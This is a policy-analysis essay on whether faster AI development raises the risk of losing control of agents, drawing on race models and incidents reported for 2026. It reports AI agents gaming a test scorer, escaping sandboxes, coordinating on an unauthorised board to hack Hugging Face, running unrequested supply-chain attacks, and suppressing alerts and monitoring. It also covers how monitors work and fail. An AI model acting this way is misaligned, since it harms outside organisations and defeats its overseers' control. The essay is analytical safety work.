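Vance called AI "on par with the invention of the steam engine" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). If he is right, postponing it by even a few months could mean a great deal of lost income and, if AI helps discover treatments, lost lives. Suppose an AI-designed drug would save 20,000 lives a year. If slower AI development delayed the drug by six months, 10,000 people would die whom it could have saved. Slower development would cause far fewer deaths if the drug would have waited for a place in a clinical trial anyway, or if an existing model could have designed it. Parrack's kind of pacing gives up only the benefits that need a stronger model than companies already have.

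There is little hard evidence on the economic cost of too much caution. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day after Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, and that the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%. Investors feared curbs on data centres and slower AI development. But a fall in share prices reflects the profits shareholders expect to lose, and it doesn't show how much of that loss would come from safety testing and how much from fewer data centres. A bank executive in the same article thought that curbs would hardly slow AI before 2028, because enough capacity was already under construction.

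### Influence abroad

A country whose companies supply the world's AI can influence technical standards and how other countries use the technology. The Harvard team that favoured the administration's strategy listed the worldwide adoption of American models as one of its strengths. If caution keeps American models off the market, foreign customers may build on Chinese ones and find it inconvenient to switch back.

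Chinese models are already popular with software developers. OpenRouter lets developers choose among many companies' models, and in April 2026 four of its six most-used models were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. By July, Chinese models held seven of the top ten places, including the first six, according to AI Proem's newsletter *Virtual Fireside*, which attributes this to price rather than capability. These customers moved even though American policy was trying to speed AI up, so caution at the frontier can't be the main explanation.

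The Chinese government also pursues adoption directly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it's unclear what the percentages measure. The plan also includes spreading Chinese technical standards abroad. A slowdown at the American frontier would do little to help this plan as long as American companies kept selling good, cheap models. Restrictions on cheap and open models would help it more. Trump threatened to punish American companies that build data centres abroad in the name of winning the race, but that threat might also help China's plan more than a slowdown would.

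### Leaving the frontier to someone else

A careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. People make this argument about companies, and also about countries when they fear that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful systems first. The argument is strongest when the next developer is close behind, takes less care and would not slow down in response. If that developer depends on copying the leader, or if its own accidents force it to pause, it may never take the lead.

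Sacks said that every month counts in the race with China, but when Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace, he told them to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His two positions are consistent only if one company can slow down without setting the country back much, because other American companies keep going. In that case, its restraint doesn't slow frontier development much either, and a company that stops mainly loses its influence over how others build.

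That influence includes safety research. Some failures appear only in capable systems. For example, researchers can't learn whether an agent would escape its test environment if it is too weak to find a way out. Anthropic has long given this as a reason for building frontier models. It is a good argument for giving researchers access to strong models, but not for building the next one quickly. If a safety team needs eight months to understand a model and the company replaces it every six, the team will always be studying an old one. A pause would let it catch up. Caution seriously harms safety research when a pause continues after researchers have learned what they can from the current model, or when a restriction locks out independent researchers along with everybody else.

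### Do fewer safeguards buy security?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the trade is not worth making at all. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state gives up safety oversight in the hope of gaining security through AI dominance. In his view, this makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, safeguards cause enough delay to matter in the race, and winning adds more security than systems built in a hurry take away.

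On whether leads last, he points to how fast capabilities spread. The best American model's advantage on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. But the later estimates, which measure the lead in months, show that the United States has stayed ahead. A supporter of racing could say that the lead survives because the leader keeps renewing it. But then the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can stop to add the safeguards, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to race first and make the systems safe afterwards.

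Abiri's claim that safeguards cause little delay has weaker support. He says that companies report faster development under well-designed rules and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Research on environmental rules does tend to find small effects on competitiveness, but a carmaker has years to adapt to an emissions limit, while a few months can be most of a lead in AI. The effect of a particular test on that lead depends on how many weeks it adds and whether development continues meanwhile, and the comparison with cars doesn't show either.

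According to Parrack, haste has delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. This is one of the few relevant figures, but it covers only one company, and nobody knows how long a more careful schedule would have taken. Still, testing can save time overall if, for example, a month of it prevents a two-month stoppage.

Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. His warnings about the early dangers are more convincing than his claim that deregulation "guarantees" uncontrollable AGI. He also shows that Beijing makes similar trade-offs. In 2023 it dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Chinese companies therefore face checks, although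 many of them protect the party rather than the public.

He argues persuasively that removing safeguards does not automatically make a country safer, but he does not show that every safeguard does little harm. His evidence of rapid spread makes a blanket hold on defensive tools look more harmful, because rapid spread gives defenders less time before attackers catch up.

### Signs of too much caution

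A government would probably see the harm from too much caution first among defenders. If criminals can download a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software while the hospital is still waiting for permission to use an equally good one, the hold on the hospital's model has lasted too long.

The testing process can also reveal too much caution. A shortage of testers, rather than the length of the tests, may be delaying a release, in which case hiring more would shorten the delay without reducing safety. Or a test may take two months, repeat another agency's work, and have no possible result that would change the decision. But a test that rarely finds a problem can still be worth running, just as a smoke alarm is worth having even though it rarely detects a fire.

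Evidence of lost ground needs more careful interpretation. If Chinese models overtake publicly available American ones, the government should compare them with unreleased American systems before deciding that caution has gone too far. A rival that keeps improving at full speed after losing access to American models would be more worrying, because it would no longer need to follow American developers. If foreign customers leave, officials should ask whether they left because of a safety restriction or a cheaper alternative.

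Delay can also come from rules unrelated to controlling AI. Mahmood warns that regulation may squander the American lead, and his examples are energy permits and burdensome government purchasing. His strategy also calls for independent testing of frontier AI, which a government could keep while speeding up the permits.

A pause needs a stated condition for ending, such as a particular test the agents must pass or a security standard the company must meet. Without one, officials can always find another reason to wait.

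## Estimating how speed raises the risk of rogue agents

Slowing down makes sense only if haste makes rogue agents more likely or harder to stop. Nobody has the comparable records of careful and hurried AI projects needed to measure this effect, so estimates rely on causal arguments and simple mathematical models.

### From haste to loss of control

Speed most directly reduces the time for testing and repair. Suppose testers need four weeks to discover that an agent sometimes switches off its own activity log. Engineers then need six weeks to retrain it, and testers need another four to confirm that the repair worked. A company with 14 weeks can release a repaired agent. With ten weeks, it has to release an agent with an untested repair, and with eight, it has to release one with a known fault.

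*Against racing to AGI* argues more generally that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is the newest for half as long, so researchers do less safety work at every level of capability. The paper also borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to exceed that level, but this helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

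Faster progress also gives safety researchers better tools, since stronger models can do some of the research. But people still need time to run the experiments and check the results.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model how slower AI development lowers the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each lab uses to make its AI more capable, the period takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Most of the benefit comes from safety knowledge that builds up over time and, at the assumed rate, halves the danger of any given system about every eight months.

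Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed or fitted most of the other inputs, so the results are not forecasts. They do show that the case for slowing down depends on how much safety knowledge grows with time. Slowing down also keeps dangerous systems running for longer before better ones replace them, so if safety knowledge hardly grew, delay could increase the total risk.

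Companies in a hurry may also move staff and computing power away from safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and reportedly never delivered it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the safety researchers who said they resigned from OpenAI and other labs in 2024 because commercial deadlines were taking precedence. Both cases are consistent with this effect, but neither shows how much safety work OpenAI would have done without competitors. Devoting more computing power to safety might not make up for lost time. In Gan's model, labs that devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5% learn only about 1.6 times as fast, and the chance of catastrophe under racing falls from 75% to 53.6%.

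A company that fears imitation also has a reason to keep its methods and test results secret. Outside researchers then can't check its claims or warn it about faults they have seen elsewhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage both deliberation inside an organisation and trust between rivals. In another, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He expects key ideas in AI to leak even under security as tight as the project's, so a developer that leaves its safety work until near the end would have rivals close behind and little time to do it. Some secrecy still makes sense, and a company can guard its model's weights while letting vetted outsiders test the model.

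Companies can also save time by giving agents wider permissions. If an agent needs a person's approval 30 times a day and each approval takes ten minutes, it spends five hours a day waiting. A company under pressure may approve whole classes of action in advance, or give agents passwords they need only occasionally. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and one in 100,000 goes beyond what the operator authorised. Without review, the agents take ten unauthorised actions a day. If people review actions first and catch nine out of ten unauthorised ones, the agents take one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints, though they don't measure how far this has gone.

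Finally, a hurried company is likely to rely more on AI to build AI. If agents write the training code, design the tests and grade the results, a fault in one generation can hide a fault in the next. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. AI-assisted research could also leave people with the least time when the danger is greatest. In Gan's model, racing labs cover the second half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in that period.

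These effects multiply. Suppose a new agent has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous fault. With careful development, testing misses a quarter of such faults, the agent has enough permissions to do serious harm in a fifth of those cases, and people fail to stop it in a tenth of those. The chance of disaster is then 0.1%. If haste doubles each of the last three figures, the chance rises eightfold to 0.8%, though no single change is dramatic. The real figures are unknown, and they are probably not independent, since a company that cuts testing may cut monitoring too.

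### How competitors push each other to take risks

A company's rivals partly determine how many precautions it skips. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced what became the standard model of this problem, before current AI agents existed.

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

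A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. The paper states the leader's safety level without showing the steps, but they are short. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − D. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

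s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it sets its safety at D/e, capped at 1. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At e = 0.3, its safety reaches 1, so it can take every precaution. The leader is less careful because the follower could overtake it, even though the follower never does.

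D and s are on the same scale, so D is the lead divided by the time that complete precautions would take. If they take ten months, a three-month lead gives D = 0.3. A seven-month lead gives D = 0.7 and, at e = 1, a 30% chance of disaster. If researchers could cut the precautions to five months without making them less effective, a seven-month lead would more than cover them. A government can therefore relieve the pressure by speeding up safety work as well as by extending its lead.

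The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions and that each team chooses its safety level only once, so its percentages are not predictions about real AI projects. The more useful result is that the danger depends on how large the lead is relative to how much precautions slow a team and how much teams fear losing.

### More teams and more information

The paper also covers races with more teams, and races in which teams know less about one another. It draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is low, taking risks matters more than skill, and the danger is higher. With the maximum set at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

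| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut precautions under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge in most circumstances. They also suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

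Surprisingly, the safest condition throughout the table is for teams to know no one's capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. At the maximum enmity of 1, it is never safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own, but it can be safer when enmity is lower, as the two bottom rows show.

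Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different view of information because their model lets two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Restraint can hold because each firm can respond when it sees the other speed up. If firms can hide their progress for a while, abandoning restraint becomes more tempting because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

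Their setting is closer to the one governments face, because a state can watch a rival for years and change its policy. Public benchmarks also make complete ignorance impossible. So the older result is a poor reason to keep capabilities secret, but it is a useful warning that news of a close race can make developers less careful.

In the same model, the firms always race if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, constant racing can't last, because waiting for safety research is more profitable. At intermediate levels, the firms can settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects the other to do. Developers who underestimate the danger may therefore race when an accurate estimate would have led them to hold back out of self-interest.

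### Safer technology used sooner

Better safety techniques can have a similar side effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to reduce its dangers. If the states are holding back the most dangerous version, making it safer can lead them to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel part of the safety improvement or even raise the total risk.

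In a variation on Armstrong's model, competition can cancel part of the benefit of a new safety technique. Suppose the technique removes four-fifths of the risk at every safety level. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 before the technique was available, and the risk was 40%. Keeping that level would now reduce the risk to 8%. But because a disaster is less likely, the follower is more willing to cut its own precautions to overtake the leader. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which makes the risk 14%.

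Making a system safer can also raise the total risk. Suppose a state can deploy a limited version of a military AI system, with a 2% chance of disaster, or a full version, with a 20% chance. If there is no disaster, the limited version gives it a 30% chance of beating its rival and the full version a 70% chance. A disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of 0.3. The expected loss is about 0.23 with the limited version and 0.27 with the full one, so the state chooses the limited version. If researchers then halve the full version's chance of disaster to 10%, its expected loss drops to about 0.18. The state switches to the full version, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%.

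If researchers had cut the danger of the full version to 1%, the state would still have switched, but the world would have been safer. The effect also depends on how much the state fears losing. If it counts defeat as a loss of 0.6, it uses the full version from the start, so halving that version's danger halves the risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when it modestly improves a system that developers have so far been too cautious to release. A government could make this less likely by limiting deployment until the remaining risk falls below a stated level.

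*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that a longer lead is not always safer. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But if hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it may gamble by cutting corners. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state no longer needs to gamble. A lead of several months may therefore be safe or dangerous for the leading government, depending on how desperate its rival is.

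### Does safety always slow a team down?

So far the models have assumed that safety slows development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the delay from safety testing an "alignment tax". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies when countries might accept a moratorium on superintelligence, makes the same assumption, but the benefit of skipping safety shrinks as the technology becomes more uncertain, because luck then decides more of the race. If two countries are equally capable and one pauses while the other reduces its safety level from 1 to 0.85, the racing country's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only to 57% when it is 0.5.

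The assumption also fails when a precaution makes the system more useful. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected to Armstrong's model on these grounds, arguing that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, in 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions and give fewer false or offensive answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion, so the training that made the model better behaved also gave customers a better product.

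A fault that escapes testing can also erase a lead of several years. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. Metal fatigue broke up two Comets in the air in early 1954, and the fleet stopped flying. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, but Boeing's 707 followed within weeks and eventually outsold it many times over. Haste alone does not explain the failure, because de Havilland's engineers did not fully understand metal fatigue.

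Much of the everyday work of making AI agents reliable should pay for itself. An agent that rewrites the tests instead of repairing the code is both disobedient and useless to its owner. A company that trains out this habit gains customers and probably some protection against worse behaviour.

But customers reward only the reliability they can see. If an agent seriously exceeds its authority once in ten million tasks, most users will never notice, and the company may lose no sales. Looking for such a fault takes time and computing power. Approval steps and outside reviews also slow the work every day, while their main benefit is to prevent a rare disaster whose victims may not be customers. Safety and speed conflict most over these rare, hidden failures, and preventing them is also the kind of safety that matters most for avoiding loss of control.

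Armstrong's model can include both kinds of safety. Suppose the first 0.4 of the safety scale doesn't slow a team down because it also makes the product better, but anything beyond that does. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 30%. Competition still discourages the precautions that slow a team down.

People can also end up supervising agents less as the agents become more reliable. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unsupervised actions a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000. After more training, it makes one in every 10,000, so its owner lets it take 20,000 unsupervised actions a day. The agent is ten times as reliable, but it now makes two serious mistakes a day instead of one, and its wider permissions may make each mistake harder to undo.

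## Checking the estimate against incidents and company decisions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their agents had got out of tests and into other organisations' computer systems. These are the first real cases for checking the claim that faster development makes agents harder to control. They provide fairly good evidence that missing safeguards let agents escape, but much less evidence that the safeguards were missing because of haste.

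### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past both limits, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

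OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part, although many had noted in their written reasoning that this went beyond their task. A few refused and left.

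The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the code they needed, but had got it by a shortcut and expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to check for that. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check for shortcuts, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

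The damage to Hugging Face was limited. The company said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The breach of OpenAI's own systems was more serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

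Amodei warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months (IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). This is a forecast from the head of a rival company, but the July attack does show that hundreds of agents can coordinate against a real target without a person directing them. Until then, that danger had been hypothetical.

### Was haste to blame?

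OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the board or what it meant |
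| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store | OpenAI took the store offline, closed the known routes and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

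The restart on 7 July looks most like haste. Staff had discovered a serious compromise only two days earlier, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. With a longer investigation, staff might have connected the May sighting with the July alarm. But OpenAI doesn't explain the timing, and staff may have believed they had fixed the problem.

OpenAI does not list haste among the causes. It says that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and that they took on goals from one another. It also admits that the tests ran without many of the safeguards that surround its public products. Some of those safeguards were missing for a reason unrelated to speed, since OpenAI switches off its cyber filters in these tests to find out the most a model can do.

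That reason doesn't explain why OpenAI ran these tests without monitors, which are separate AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm. Monitors that only watched would not have affected the measurement, and OpenAI used monitors in much of its training. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when working with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

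These reruns are the most useful evidence in the affair because they compare similar behaviour with and without a safeguard. They come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check them. Even so, the reported effect is so large that there would still be a real effect if the figures were considerably exaggerated. Haste is dangerous if it leads a company to leave out such safeguards, but it remains unproven that haste led OpenAI to do so.

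California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Even if the attack was foreseeable, haste may not have caused it, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). If the case goes ahead, it could bring out schedules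 and internal messages that would be much better evidence about haste than anything published so far.

A rival explanation is that the models had changed. In July OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it hit the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. A company that wasn't in a hurry would have faced the same behaviour if it had built the same model, though it would have had more time to notice.

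The outside investigation can't settle the question of haste, because that requires evidence on what OpenAI's managers did, and the investigators studied what the agents did. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and left out how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. This narrow scope matters more here than the redactions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that nobody should therefore call the report independent at all. That goes too far, because Wijk and colleagues took no payment, saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

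### Other escapes

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that the company found a fourth case in September. The earliest cases dated from April and stayed undisclosed for about three months. Late discovery suggests weak monitoring, but nothing public shows that Anthropic rushed to set up the tests.

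In late July, the UK AI Security Institute's agents also took unauthorised action on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). The models were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, 2026). Ten in 122 is about 8%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 15%. The Institute is a government body with no product to sell, so this kind of failure can happen without commercial pressure on the tester. The companies that built the models were competing hard, but this incident also can't show whether slower development would have produced better-behaved models.

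The Institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These percentages are not rates for the public product, which has the filters. Because the Institute counted completed attacks, part of the gap may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model may try just as often and fail. That difference hardly matters for a government, because an agent that exceeds its instructions does more harm if it is good at it. Safeguards that were adequate for one generation may therefore not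 be adequate for the next.

Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The scale and cause haven't been made public in any detail, so it's unclear whether haste played a part. The case matters mainly because a government that didn't know the cause might mistake such a breach for an attack by a foreign state.

### Does competition weaken restraint?

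In Armstrong's model, a developer takes full precautions only if its lead is long enough to cover the delay they cause. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a similar rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

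This is the clearest evidence that competition weakens restraint, because Anthropic itself made its caution depend on its rivals. But it is only evidence about a promise, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge once that became difficult.

Company decisions later that year point partly the other way. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our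 alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run by using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. Under a rule OpenAI published in August for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert fell under the rule and California is right, OpenAI took about four times as long as the rule allowed.

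The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used part of it to have agents test its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. It found no easy escape route that an agent could also have hidden from the monitors. Training resumed without internet access, and OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks later. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* noted that METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems the same week as the announcement. It isn't clear whether any of these were still open when training restarted.

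The two pauses add up to 25 days. If each day of pause had set the United States back a full day, they would have used up a tenth to a fifth of a lead of four to eight months. The real loss must have been much smaller, because some work continued during the first pause and other American companies kept going. The pauses show that a leading company will give up a few weeks after a public failure, but not that it would give up the several months a thorough repair might need. OpenAI was also acting under legal pressure, not only from conscience. By late August, state attorneys general were already demanding documents or asking the company to preserve them.

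A cancelled release is better evidence of restraint, because the company acts before anyone outside is harmed. In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI never released the model and gave up whatever it would have earned from it. But shelving a release does little about escapes during training and testing, when most of the disclosed cases began. By November the release of GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also in doubt, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents, according to the Russian business magazine *Inc.*

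OpenAI's firing of three safety employees in early October is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the company or the employees are right about the reason. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three called OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext and said it had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covered the letter they published and OpenAI's reply.

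One of the three, Mikita Balesni, feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI had not done so by November, when it included METR in a pilot programme giving outside researchers access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI can still withhold material, and another participant, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

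OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It is worth checking whether the new text makes a pause depend on what competitors are doing, as the condition Anthropic adopted in February does.

### The missing comparison

Researchers still can't compare OpenAI or Anthropic with a developer that has equally capable agents but isn't rushing. Developers that move slowly have weaker models, and a model that can't escape a sandbox will have no escapes on record even if its developer is careless.

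Incident counts can't fill the gap, because none of the published figures includes the number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. California says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control while telling investigators about more than 80, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures count different things, and most of the incidents were probably minor. If a hurried company had 80 escapes in a million runs and a careful one had 20 in 100,000, the hurried company would have four times as many escapes but less than half the rate.

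Good monitoring also distorts the count. If two companies each have 100 escapes, and one detects 80 of them while the other detects 20, the more watchful company looks four times as dangerous. A government that punished companies according to their disclosed totals would reward those that don't look for escapes. People also blame agents for things they didn't do. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator suffered outages in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

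The closest available comparison is between OpenAI's incidents before and after its security work. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led OpenAI to shut the tests down. In September, detection took minutes and the run stopped about two hours later, if California's account is right. This suggests that time spent on safeguards improves security, which the case for slowing down depends on. But there is only one incident from each period, and the September escape was much smaller. The improvement also may not last. According to California, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

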